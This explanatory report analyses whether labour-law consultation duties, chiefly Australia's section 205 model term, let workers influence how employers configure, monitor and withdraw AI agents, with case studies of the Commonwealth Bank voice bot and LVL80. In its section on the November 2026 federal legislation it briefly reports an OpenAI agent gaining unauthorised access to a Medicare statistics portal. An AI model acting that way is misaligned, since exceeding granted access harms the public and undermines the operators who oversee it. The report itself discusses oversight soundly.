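# Workplace consultation duties as a means of overseeing AI agents

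## What consultation duties are, and which decisions about an AI agent they could reach

Consultation duties are legal obligations on employers to involve workers before making important changes at work. They commonly cover redundancies, site closures, new shift patterns and new equipment. Their strength varies: some entitle workers only to hear what the employer has planned, while others stop the employer from going ahead until the workers' representatives agree. Employers are now handing work to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and systems, with limited human direction. Most of these laws were drafted without such software in mind, so it is an open question whether the duties give employees a say in what an agent may do, who checks it, and when the employer stops using it.

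### Information, consultation and co-determination

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes the rights of workers' representatives as a range "from information, to consultation and co-determination". Each step along this range leaves the employer less freedom to act alone.

Information means the employer tells workers or their representatives about a plan but need not discuss it with them. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which sets minimum rules for the member states, defines it as giving representatives data so that they can acquaint themselves with a subject and examine it. A familiar example is a briefing on business performance, including order books and sales forecasts. The directive gives representatives a right to hear about the firm's economic situation, but no right to discuss it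 with the employer.

Consultation adds a discussion in which the employer must hear and consider workers' views, but the employer keeps the decision. If a retailer plans to merge two warehouses, the workers' representatives receive the plan, study it and give an opinion. They can then meet the managers and obtain a reply with reasons. For a change of this size in how people work, the directive also requires the two sides to talk "with a view to reaching an agreement". The managers must make a real attempt to agree, but if it fails, they may still merge the warehouses as first proposed.

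Under co-determination, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, an elected body representing a firm's employees, or a ruling that replaces that agreement. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, lists working time among the matters subject to co-determination in Germany. A German factory with a works council therefore cannot decide on its own to move the start of the early shift from seven o'clock to six.

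Who speaks for the workers also varies. In some workplaces it is a local union representative, and in others it is a works council. In Germany, employees can elect a works council every four years by secret ballot, and it acts for all of them, according to the trade union confederation DGB (2024). Some countries also have health and safety representatives, who deal only with workplace risks but can have considerable powers in that area. Sometimes employees speak for themselves, at a staff meeting or in regular talks with management. The OECD cautions that this does not replace representatives, because the law gives representatives rights to information and protection against retaliation and dismissal. An accounts clerk who tells a staff meeting that the finance director's new AI agent keeps paying the wrong invoices is therefore less protected against retaliation than a works council member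 who raises the same point.

### What an AI agent is

Experts have not settled on a single definition of an AI agent, but they largely agree on its features. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a language model that plans and makes decisions, written instructions that set its role, a memory, and tools that let it search a database, send a message or make a payment. Controls limit what the agent can do, and logs record what it did. When given a goal, the model plans the steps, calls a tool and uses the result to decide the next step. It continues until it finishes or reaches a point where a person has to approve.

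Unlike older automation, an AI agent can reach a goal in different ways and change its approach along the way. *KI-Agenten verstehen und anwenden* (Kintz, Büllesfeld et al., 2026), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes, uses the example of booking a business trip. A conventional system books a different trip when the user enters a different destination, but it always searches the same booking sites in the same way. A more capable agent could telephone the travel office to clear up an open point, whereas a chatbot only answers when someone types. *Next Level Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the German digital industry association BVDW, makes a similar distinction between an assistant, which may recommend an action but leaves the decision to the user, and an agent, which can carry out a series of actions by itself.

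Kintz and colleagues place systems on a scale from zero to 100 percent "agentic" and find no point at which software becomes an agent. So a law that applied only to "AI agents" would lead to disputes about what counts as one. Consultation duties mostly avoid these disputes because they usually depend on how a change affects the workforce.

An agent's ability to act matters most for oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and noted that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. If a chatbot gives a service worker the wrong refund amount, the worker may notice before paying it, but an agent with access to the payment system may already have paid. A safe model also doesn't guarantee a safe agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*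 (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same model running as a chatbot, so safety also depends on the agent's prompts, tools and surroundings. The employer controls many of these factors.

### Configuration, monitoring and withdrawal

An employer that deploys an agent faces three groups of decisions, and workers could in principle have a say in each.

Configuration covers the choice of an agent's tasks, its permissions, its spending or action limits, and the points at which a person must approve what it does. An agent may be allowed only to read a customer database, or also to change it. A person may approve every step, approve only payments above a set amount, or just audit the work afterwards. Two of the company cases that IMDA collected illustrate these choices. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm, the human resources director issues the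 payroll agent a new authorisation before each monthly run. It sets which employee records the agent can use, the thresholds for expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

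Moving one type of request from the middle group to the automatic one would be a small change of settings, but it would change the job of the engineer who used to approve those fixes. It would also remove the last person who would have caught the agent's errors in them.

Labour law is relevant in large part because employers make many of these choices themselves. Thirteen of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own use, setting the triggers, actions and guardrails themselves. On one of them, HubSpot's Breeze, the customer decides whether actions need approval. They do by default, though agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The customer cannot, however, inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Consultation with an employer can therefore cover permissions and approval points, but it has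 little influence over how the developer trained the model.

Monitoring includes logging what the agent does, setting alerts, reviewing errors, and deciding who sees the results. The supplier's product can limit what an employer can offer, so a works council that negotiates access to the logs may find that the useful ones do not exist. Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 agents provide both detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. For many of the business products, it was unclear from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

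Overseeing an agent can also involve monitoring employees. To find out whether human approval still works, IMDA recommends tracking how often staff reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a very short response time may mean that people are approving without looking. It also suggests using data analysis to identify individual "outlier" reviewers. These checks on the agent are sensible, but they also produce performance data on named employees. Representatives may have good reason to support the checks while opposing the use of the data to assess staff, and employee privacy laws can give them a basis for joining the wider discussion about logs.

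Withdrawal means suspending an agent, narrowing its tasks or taking it out of use. An employer needs to settle in advance who may do this and on what evidence. IMDA suggests a graded response, in which minor alerts wait for a scheduled review, serious ones halt the agent until a person has reviewed them, and a catastrophic malfunction may end its use. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four have none despite running autonomously. Some business platforms only allow users to stop every agent at once or retract the whole deployment. A supervisor with authority to pause a faulty agent would hesitate to do so if it also switched off twenty others that work well.

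Withdrawing an agent also depends on whether staff can still do its work. If an agent has done a task for two years, the people who did it before may have left or lost the skill, and IMDA warns that a firm may then be unable to run critical processes by hand when an agent fails. Training and staffing, which are ordinary subjects of workplace consultation, therefore affect whether a firm can turn an agent off and keep operating.

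### Why use labour law, and why it might not work

The main argument for using labour law to oversee AI agents is that the people who work beside an agent see its failures early. Testing before launch catches only some failures. IMDA notes that certain failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions, especially where several agents interact. Employees who correct the agent's records or take calls from customers it has confused are present when these failures occur.

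Kintz and colleagues already advise firms to involve employees early, and IMDA wants staff to have a way of reporting wrong actions. But in IMDA's sample division of responsibilities, senior leaders define what agents may be used for, product teams design and monitor them, and users attend training, follow the rules and report problems. Nobody has to respond to what users report. A consultation duty would require the employer to reply to employees, and under a co-determination right it would need their agreement.

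The duties also exist already, supported by representatives, procedures and courts. This has some value because little safety information is disclosed voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents and found none in 135 of 240 cases. An employer's duty to inform is at least owed to particular people, who can complain if they get nothing.

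Direct evidence that consultation improves oversight of agents is much harder to find. OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that worker consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers. The OECD describes the underlying surveys as covering over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. They date from early 2022, before today's kind of agents existed. Firms that consult may also be better managed in general, and better outcomes for workers are not the same as fewer AI errors. Working next to an agent doesn't guarantee vigilance either. People tend to trust an automated system that has been right many times, and those who must approve many requests grow tired of reading them.

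A more fundamental doubt is that legislators wrote these laws to protect jobs, privacy and health, not to check how AI behaves. The European Union directive, which is typical, covers the economic situation of the firm, the development of employment, and decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation or contracts. If an agent sends thousands of customers incorrect letters but every employee keeps the same job, hours and pay, the errors may fall outside all of these subjects. Job losses were also the issue when a union challenged the Commonwealth Bank of Australia over a voice bot. Workers' interests will also sometimes differ from those of the customers or members of the public whom an agent's mistakes hurt.

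Still, a law can cover decisions it was not written to address. If people must fix an agent's errors, the resulting workload and stress become a safety matter. If the agent's logs record who approved what, privacy rules may apply. How far such laws reach depends on their details, which differ sharply between countries.

### Five questions for any such law

Five questions show how much a given law offers to workers who want a say over an agent.

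1. Trigger: what kind of change brings the duty into play? It might be redundancies, new technology, surveillance or a health risk. A law that responds only to job losses will miss an agent that takes over a tenth of everybody's tasks.

2. Timing: when must the employer act, and does the duty return later? Dayos replaced its old IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days, which leaves little room for a slow procedure. IMDA recommends the opposite approach, a gradual rollout with a fresh review when the model, the tools or the agent's autonomy change. That is safer, but it spreads the decision over many small steps, and a duty attached to one big decision may never catch any of them.

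3. Information: what do workers actually receive? A slide about efficiency gains tells them almost nothing. A list of permissions, the test results and a sample of the error log would let them ask useful questions. The employer may not hold all of this if an outside supplier runs the agent.

4. Influence: how far can workers change the outcome? They may be able to comment, to insist on reasons, to bring in an expert, or to refuse. It also matters what they can refuse. A veto over the surveillance of staff does not automatically extend to the agent's spending limit.

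5. Remedy: what happens if the employer ignores the duty? The European Union directive calls for sanctions that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and leaves the choice to each member state. A fine that arrives a year later leaves the agent running in the meantime, whereas a court order can switch it off until the employer has done what the law required.

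## Australia's duty to consult on major workplace change

In Australia, the general duty to consult comes from modern awards, which set minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, and enterprise agreements, which are collective agreements covering one or more employers. Section 205 of the Fair Work Act 2009, the main federal employment statute, requires every enterprise agreement to include a term obliging the employer to consult employees about major workplace changes likely to have a significant effect on them, and about changes to their regular roster or ordinary hours. The term must also allow employees to be represented in the consultation. If the parties leave the term out, a model term applies. Modern awards contain a similar standard clause.

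The current model wording is in the Fair Work Commission's *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025). Government regulations set the wording until Parliament gave the job to the Commission, the national workplace tribunal. The older model still applies to agreements that employees approved in a vote called before 26 February 2025, and it has no express duty to give reasons or report back on the outcome.

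Employees to whom neither an award nor an enterprise agreement applies are "award/agreement free employees" under the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), and they get no consultation term. A bank might therefore have a duty to consult its call-centre staff but not the executive who runs the call centre.

### Which changes trigger the duty

The trigger in the model term is a definite decision by the employer to make a major change to its "production, program, organisation, structure or technology", if that change will probably affect employees significantly. An AI agent is plainly technology, so arguments will usually turn on whether the change is major and whether its effects are significant. A change has a significant effect if it results in any of the following:

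- termination of employment
- major change in the composition, operation or size of the workforce, or in the skills employees need
- loss of, or reduction in, job or promotion opportunities
- loss of, or reduction in, job tenure or job security
- alteration of hours of work
- a need to retrain employees or transfer them to other work or locations
- job restructuring

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, wanted these effects to be only examples. The Fair Work Commission refused because an open list would make the duty uncertain. It added that the list in the standard award clause, which begins "includes any of the following", also appears to be exhaustive.

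The duty can apply even when nobody loses a job. Suppose a wholesaler brings in an agent that matches invoices to orders and pays them, and moves its invoice clerks to handling the cases the agent cannot resolve. The clerks need retraining and the firm has restructured their jobs, so they have a strong case for consultation even if they all stay on at the same pay.

Six months later, a manager raises the agent's payment limit from $500 to $5,000. The clerks see fewer invoices, but they need no new skills and work the same hours, so few lawyers would call this a major change. Yet it may matter more than the earlier decision to anyone worried about the agent paying the wrong people. A gradual rollout could consist entirely of such steps. The list also does not mention harm to customers.

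Unions and employers describe the existing trigger for consultation differently. The ACTU's *AI* (2026), a media release about its letter to employer bodies that February, described a duty to consult wherever AI is likely to change employees' jobs "or how they do them". The Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby group, argued in *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) that many of the AI uses unions want covered could fall well outside the present meaning of "major change" and "significant effect". The Minerals Council has the better reading of the text, because a new way of doing a job counts only if the change is major and has one of the listed effects.

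The duty can also apply when an employer withdraws an agent. If the wholesaler switched its agent off and moved warehouse staff back into invoicing, it would be transferring people to other work. But only the employer's own decision triggers the duty, so clerks who think the agent is making too many mistakes cannot use the consultation term to make the employer discuss withdrawing it.

Roster changes have a separate, earlier trigger. The employer must consult when it "proposes" a change to regular rosters or ordinary hours, and must invite employees' views on the impact, including on their family or caring responsibilities. If an agent starts answering overnight enquiries and the employer wants to end the night shift, the staff are entitled to be heard while the new roster is still a proposal. However, they are entitled to discuss only the roster, and the employer may already have decided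 what the agent does.

### What employees can learn and discuss

Once a major change triggers the duty, the employer must notify the affected employees and discuss with them the change, its likely effects, and measures to avoid or reduce any harm to them. The employees can name a union or another person as their representative without a formal appointment, and the employer must recognise that choice.

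The employer must also put in writing all relevant information about the change, including its nature, the reasons or justification for it, its expected effects on employees, and any other matters likely to affect them. In 2025, the Fair Work Commission added the requirement to give reasons, over some organisations' objections. It thought that employees who understood the aim of a change might suggest ways of achieving it that would affect them less.

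The wholesaler's clerks could fairly argue that "all relevant information" about an agent includes its permissions, its test results and its most common errors, since they will have to correct those errors. If the firm tells them only that the agent will "streamline accounts payable", they cannot estimate how much work the corrections will take.

The employer may, however, withhold anything confidential or commercially sensitive, from representatives as well as from employees. This is a serious limit because the most useful documents about an agent, such as the supplier's contract, the security settings and the record of failed tests, are often the ones a firm least wants to share. The model term offers no solution, such as letting a union official read a document under a promise of secrecy. It also gives employees no right to an expert at the employer's expense. But the exception covers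 only particular information, so an employer that withholds the supplier's test report must still explain what the agent will do and how it expects the clerks' work to change.

After hearing the employees, the employer must give "prompt and genuine consideration" to what they raise. It must then take reasonable steps to tell them the outcome, including how it considered their points. This duty to report back is new in the 2025 model and goes further than the comparable award terms. If the clerks ask for a person to approve every payment above $1,000, the firm can refuse, but it should be able to show that it considered the request.

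The ACTU had proposed a stronger general clause that would give employees a genuine opportunity to influence the change and forbid the employer to introduce it before consulting. The Commission included a clause to this effect in its December 2024 draft, then dropped it after several organisations complained that the wording was unclear. The final version requires the employer to "consult", where the old model required the employer only to "discuss". The Commission explained that consulting includes discussion, as well as receiving and considering feedback.

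### Consultation after a definite decision

The duty's greatest weakness is its timing, because an employer need only consult on a major change "as soon as practicable after making its decision". By then, a firm buying an agent may have run a pilot, chosen a supplier and signed a contract. The duty would often not cover a pilot, because a firm still testing an agent can say it has made no definite decision.

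The rule goes back to a 1984 test case, the Termination, Change and Redundancy Case. According to the Minerals Council, the ACTU argued then that consultation should come before the decision, and the Fair Work Commission's predecessor rejected this as impractical. Unions made the same argument when the Commission rewrote the model term, saying that employees can hardly change a plan the employer has already adopted. Employer groups responded with what the Commission described as "concern (or even alarm)". They said that nobody would know when a mere proposal triggered the duty, that early consultation would hinder business planning, and that it could conflict with public companies' disclosure obligations.

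The Commission found "much to be said for the proposition" that genuine consultation must generally come before a decision. It nevertheless kept the employer's decision as the trigger "at this stage" because it had little time before the new terms were due to start, wanted evidence about the consequences, and worried that a different reading of section 205 might cast doubt on clauses in existing agreements. It planned to return to the question in separate proceedings later in 2025. A year after the ruling, the ACTU was still telling employers that the basic duty begins when they decide to adopt AI.

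The courts' account of consultation does not fit easily with this rule. In a 2010 Federal Court case, which the Commission quotes at length, Justice Logan had to decide whether the rail operator QR Limited had consulted its employees as their enterprise agreement required. The judge distinguished telling someone affected by a decision "this is what is going to be done" from saying "I'm thinking of doing this; what have you got to say about that?", and only the second counts as consultation. The people consulted need notice before the final decision and a meaningful opportunity to give their views, though how much opportunity depends on the circumstances. Justice Logan also said that a right to be consulted "is not a right of veto".

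A 2013 ruling by a Full Bench of the Commission, a panel that hears its more important cases, took the same view on rosters. It reasoned that consultation must give employees a chance to persuade the employer to do something else, and that consultation is "robbed of this essential characteristic" if the employer has already made a definite or irrevocable decision. On that reasoning, the standard procedure for major change starts too late for real consultation, because it begins once the employer has made a definite decision.

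One way to reconcile the two is to ask what the employer has left open. An employer may have made a firm decision to use an agent but not yet decided which payments a person must approve, how quickly the agent takes over, or who answers for its mistakes. A tribunal applying the standard term could not fault the employer for making the first decision before consulting anyone, but it could ask whether the employer listened to employees about the others. If managers have already fixed the settings and the launch date before the meeting, their invitation to comment looks like a formality.

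Late consultation is somewhat more useful for agents than for, say, a factory closure, because a firm can change an agent's permissions after buying it, often in an afternoon. The "measures to avoid or reduce any adverse effect" could easily include a lower payment limit or an extra approval step. Employees would have to present such a request as a way to reduce harm to themselves, since the term covers only that harm. The clerks could argue that every wrong payment leads to unpaid overtime or an angry phone call for them.

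The employers' worry about uncertainty also has some merit. Someone in the finance team may build a small agent to save time, long before the firm has a proposal. The Commission had asked the parties whether some wording could make the duty start earlier, but only once a plan was "sufficiently advanced or firm". For agents, one workable trigger would be a plan to connect the software to live customer or payment systems. The firm would then have something definite to discuss but could still easily change the plan.

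### Disputes, penalties and injunctions

Employees who think their employer has failed to consult them, or has consulted only as a formality, normally start with the dispute procedure in their award or agreement. Every enterprise agreement must include a procedure that allows the Commission or another independent person to settle disputes about matters arising under the agreement. The Commission can bring the two sides together and recommend a solution, but it can impose one by arbitration only if the dispute procedure or the parties themselves give it that power.

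Breaking a consultation term in an award or agreement also breaches the Fair Work Act. A court can order the employer to pay a civil penalty. It can also grant an injunction, including an interim one while the case is running, to stop the breach or repair its effects. An interim injunction is the most useful remedy when the workplace change is an AI agent, because it could keep the software switched off until the employer has consulted. But once the employer had given the information, held the discussions and genuinely considered the replies, it could launch the same agent with the same settings.

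Another remedy helps only people who lose their jobs. Under section 389 of the Act, a dismissal is a "genuine redundancy" only if the employer has complied with any duty in an award or agreement to consult about it. An employer that hasn't complied cannot use genuine redundancy as a defence to an unfair dismissal claim. Firms therefore have a reason to consult before replacing staff with an agent. Job cuts led to the dispute over the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot, for example. But the remedy gives firms no reason to consult when staff keep their jobs and have to work beside a badly configured agent.

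### Stronger clauses in enterprise agreements

Section 205 sets a minimum, and unions can bargain for more. The ACTU says many union-negotiated agreements require consultation before a decision or contain more specific requirements on AI.

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Teekay Shipping (Australia) Pty Ltd v Auld* (2020) contains one such early-consultation clause and a warning about drafting. Teekay supplied the crews of two cargo ships. The procedure in its agreement with the Maritime Union of Australia would suit AI agents well, though the agreement was not about AI. The duty began when Teekay was "likely to introduce changes" with significant effects. Before deciding anything, the company had to give the employees and the union all relevant information in writing and discuss the changes with them. If the union disagreed with the decision, the dispute went to the Commission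 for conciliation or arbitration while work continued under the existing arrangements.

Under that last provision, the wholesaler's clerks would have kept paying invoices the old way until the Commission had dealt with the dispute. That would have given the employer a reason to settle quickly and encouraged the clerks to press for approval limits while they still had some leverage.

In January 2019 Teekay told the union that it was losing the contracts for both ships, and it met with the union and the employees over the following two weeks. It made the crew members redundant in early February. Twenty-one of them claimed unfair dismissal, arguing that the company had not consulted them as the clause in their agreement required.

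The clause had two defects. It allowed only the union to represent employees, although section 205 lets them choose someone else, and it did not cover roster changes. The Commission thought the agreement as a whole still met the requirements because it also incorporated the award's consultation clause. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that the agreement lacked a complete consultation term and that the statute therefore inserted the model term, which replaced both the bargained clause and the award clause. As a result, a duty to consult before deciding became a duty to consult afterwards, although neither defect had anything to do with the redundancies.

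A union bargaining over AI would therefore do well to copy every element that section 205 requires and then add to it. A second trap is in the model term itself, whose duties to consult about major change do not apply if another term of the agreement "provides for the introduction of a major workplace change". An agreement that authorised an employer to roll out AI agents, without setting out how it must consult about them, might leave employees with weaker consultation rights than one that did not mention AI.

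A good clause for agents would also need its own trigger. It could require consultation before an agent gets access to a new system, before the employer raises a spending limit or removes a human approval step, and after a serious error. The model term's list of effects doesn't clearly cover those events unless they also disrupt somebody's job.

### The campaign for earlier consultation

In its February 2026 letter, the ACTU reminded employer bodies of the existing law and threatened a "coordinated response" to those who ignored it. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, warned employers of "disputation proceedings and reputation damage". The ACTU also wants to change the law. In July 2025 it called for a requirement that employers make enforceable agreements before introducing new AI technologies. Mitchell argued in iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*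 that organisations without such an agreement should lose access to government contracts and to funding such as research and development incentives.

That sanction is quite different from anything in the Fair Work Act. It would matter a great deal to a software contractor that depends on government work, but hardly at all to a restaurant chain. The proposal also doesn't settle what happens if a union refuses to sign. The ACTU described these agreements as a way to compel employers to consult, but an agreement needs two willing parties. If the employer can go ahead without the union's signature, the duty is still only consultation. If it can't, the union has something close to the co-determination rights of a German works council. Much of the argument between unions and employers is about which of these the ACTU wants.

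The Minerals Council assumes the second. In its December 2025 briefing, it argued that unions were using AI as a pretext to gain powers they had sought for four decades. It said that consultation before a decision would amount to a veto over technology, because unions that objected to a plan, or said the consultation had been inadequate, could take the business to the Commission, which would decide whether it could proceed. The Council called the present rules balanced and workable. It also said that firms could lose benefits, since mining companies already use AI to improve safety, productivity and environmental monitoring.

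The veto objection is overstated if it is aimed only at earlier consultation. Justice Logan treated consultation as ordinarily meaning consultation before a decision, and said in the same passage that it carries no veto. Teekay's clause came closer to a veto, but only because it added arbitration and kept existing arrangements in place in the meantime. A legislature could require earlier consultation without adding either of those. The rest of the ACTU's programme gives the Council's concern more support. According to the Council, the ACTU's 2024 policy includes a right for workers and unions to refuse AI in certain situations if they decide it is not in the public interest. Together with the demand for compulsory agreements, this gives employers some reason to suspect that more than consultation is at stake.

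Neither side offered much evidence. The Minerals Council named no project that early consultation had delayed or spoiled, and the ACTU gave no example in its release of an AI system that had worked better because staff were consulted first.

Parliamentary committees have tended to side with the unions. In February 2025, a House of Representatives committee recommended stronger duties to consult "before, during, and after the introduction of new technology", including on whether the technology is fit for purpose. Unions welcomed the report, while business groups said some of its proposals would increase union power and stifle innovation, according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*.

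The words "during, and after" are the most important part of that recommendation for overseeing agents. An agent's most serious errors may appear only in its third month, long after the definite decision. A duty that continued after launch would let the wholesaler's clerks bring their list of wrong payments to management and expect a response. Consultation on whether the technology is fit for purpose would also let them discuss the errors themselves, without first showing that the errors had damaged their jobs.

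A joint parliamentary committee returned to the subject in 2026. The Australian Services Union told it that the rollout of AI had been "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric" and called for more transparency about coming changes to work (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). The committee also heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them. Its final report in November recommended that the government encourage earlier and genuine consultation before AI tools go live, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. This recommendation is much weaker than the legal duties the House committee had proposed, and neither committee can change the law by itself.

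The government has so far preferred to study the problem. In briefing notes for parliamentary hearings, the federal employment department, DEWR (2026), described the Fair Work laws as technology neutral and adaptable. The department was examining whether the laws remained fit for purpose as AI spread, and said consultation was among the areas AI might affect. The workplace relations minister also set up an AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, where the ACTU's secretary and the heads of the main employer groups meet at least three times a year, according to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*.

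### The federal AI legislation announced in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safety duties for AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. The immediate cause was an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the incident about three months later by emailing a generic public inbox.

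*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties from the announcement. Companies must keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and tell the government about cybersecurity incidents. They must also allow independent assessment of their models, publish and maintain safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change. None of these duties requires anyone to consult employees.

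The duties are also aimed at different companies. They apply to "frontier" developers, the firms that build the most advanced models, and businesses that only use AI are not the main target (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). A bank that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts would therefore remain mainly under existing general laws, including consumer protection, privacy, and work health and safety laws. The government had not published a bill when it made the announcement, and it expects to legislate in early 2027. It could still add workplace provisions, but it has not said it will.

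The new law might help employees indirectly. If OpenAI or another developer has to publish a safety framework, a union representative could read it before meeting an employer that uses the developer's model and ask which of the known risks the employer has dealt with. This would partly make up for the confidentiality exception, but only for information about the model. The framework wouldn't show the permissions and approval points the employer chose, which would still be in the employer's files.

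The ACTU welcomed the announcement the same day in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, but added that workers' rights must also be fit to deal with harmful deployment by the companies that use AI. On workers' rights, the November plan leaves section 205 and the definite decision rule unchanged.

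## The Commonwealth Bank voice bot and other Australian job-cut disputes

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls its staff needed to answer. Staff said that calls were rising. Their union went to the Fair Work Commission, and in August the bank dropped the cuts and apologised, though there is no sign that it changed the bot. This is the clearest Australian example of employees successfully challenging an employer's account of an AI system.

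### The claim about the voice bot

The bot went live on the bank's customer enquiries line in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* described it as a triage system that works out what a caller wants and passes the call to the right specialist. The bank said it also automated simple queries, leaving staff more time for difficult ones. Sorting calls takes much less autonomy than paying invoices, so the bot was at most a simple AI agent.

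On 28 July the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, called its members to an urgent meeting. Its notice, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, said the bot would replace 45 roles and the bank was cutting 90 in total. Some of the other roles were messaging jobs that the bank's staff in India also did. The bank confirmed the 45 cuts the next day, Reuters (2025) reported. The bank also promised to look for other positions for the people affected, and told iTnews that it had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division.

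American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank justified the cuts by telling the union that the bot was reducing the calls that reached human workers. The Market Online, a financial news site, put the expected reduction at 2,000 calls a week but gave no source for the figure.

But the union's members said that calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones themselves. The Finance Sector Union called the bank's claim "an outright lie" in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

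People facing redundancy have an obvious reason to say they are busy, but the claims about overtime and call volumes could be checked against payroll and phone records. The bank held those records, however. The union said it went to the Commission because the bank "continually refused to be transparent about call volumes".

The Finance Sector Union's complaints went beyond the bot. In *‘A shameful act’*, the union linked its Commission dispute to a broader accusation that the bank had lied to its workers, and complained at length about jobs moving to India. It said the bank had announced almost 300 technology job cuts in Australia and was now advertising more than 100 technology jobs in India.

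An employer that justifies redundancies by a fall in calls would struggle to argue that call numbers are irrelevant. The Commission's current model term requires written reasons and all relevant information, so under it the union would have had a good claim to the figures, though the bank could have tried to withhold them as commercially sensitive. The argument apparently ended without a ruling, because the bank conceded before the next hearing, due on 25 August.

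### What the bank admitted

The bank admitted less than the union had alleged. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised to the 45 employees, said it should have been more thorough, and promised to review its internal processes. It did not mention call volumes or the bot's performance in that statement.

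The union reported a more specific admission, that management had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue over several months. This fits the bank's own statement and explains what the "business considerations" probably were, but it comes from the side that won the dispute. The bank did not accept that it had lied or refused to share data, nor did it accept the union's view that AI was a cover for cutting costs.

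None of this proves that the bot worked badly. Suppose customers make 50,000 calls a week and the bot handles 2,000 of them without staff. If the number of calls then rises to 55,000, the staff are busier even though the bot has done what the bank expected. The bot may instead have added to the work by sending callers to the wrong team. To find out which happened, the union would have needed to know how many calls the bot finished by itself, how many it passed on, and how many customers rang back about the same problem.

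The employees' evidence usefully corrected the bank's conclusion that, with the bot, it needed 45 fewer people. Managers had looked at the bot's expected effect and missed what was happening in their own call centre, which the people on the phones noticed within weeks. An independent test of the bot's speech recognition would not have found the mistake.

### The bot stayed and the redundancies went

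The 45 employees could remain in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment. Neither the bank nor the union announced any change in what the bot did, how the bank monitored it or when it handed callers to a person. The Market Online reported that the bank would continue investing in automation, including through its partnership with OpenAI, while promising to keep people at the centre of customer support.

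The Finance Sector Union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, said in the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that members wanted to take part in discussions about how banks use new technology. The settlement, as the two sides described it, did not provide for this. The bank apologised for misjudging how many roles it needed and promised to review its processes, but it did not offer employees a part in the review.

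The employees' evidence mattered legally because of the job losses. If the bank had kept all 45 roles while the bot sent hundreds of callers a week to the wrong department, staff would have known just as much about the problem but had no redundancies to dispute.

It is also hard to say how much the law contributed to the reversal. The Commission dispute coincided with heavy press coverage, and the union was urging the public to complain through the bank's website. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, was attending the government's Economic Reform Roundtable in Canberra as the news broke. Reversing the cuts also cost the bank little, since the 45 jobs were less than two percent of its roughly 2,400 contact centre staff. An employer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake might have let the Commission decide.

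### LVL80 and the genuine redundancy test

A dispute at a much smaller company did lead to a ruling. LVL80, which supplies tower cranes and hoists, employed a contracts administrator in Sydney on $155,000 a year. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) reports that the company began recruiting a senior lawyer in September 2025, and that the administrator worried the new job would overlap with his. Less than three months later, the company told him his position was redundant. One of its reasons was that AI could perform some of his functions.

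The company's only meeting with him about the redundancy lasted 30 minutes at most. The company had three vacancies at the time, and he was interested in one even though it paid much less. The company decided he was unsuitable and ended his employment the same day.

He claimed unfair dismissal. To rely on the genuine redundancy defence in section 389 of the Fair Work Act, an employer must comply with any duty to consult and also show that changes in its operations mean it no longer needs anyone to do the job. The defence still fails if it would have been reasonable to redeploy the person within the business or an associated one.

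If the defence succeeds, the claim ends. In a 2026 case summarised by FairWorkMate, a site that covers Commission decisions, the contractor ISS had lost a contract and no longer needed an employee's role. The Commission accepted that the redundancy was genuine, so it did not consider whether the dismissal was otherwise fair. That November, *Accountant loses unfair dismissal claim, FWC rules 'genuine redundancy'* (Santhebennur, 2026) reported that an accountant had lost in the same way.

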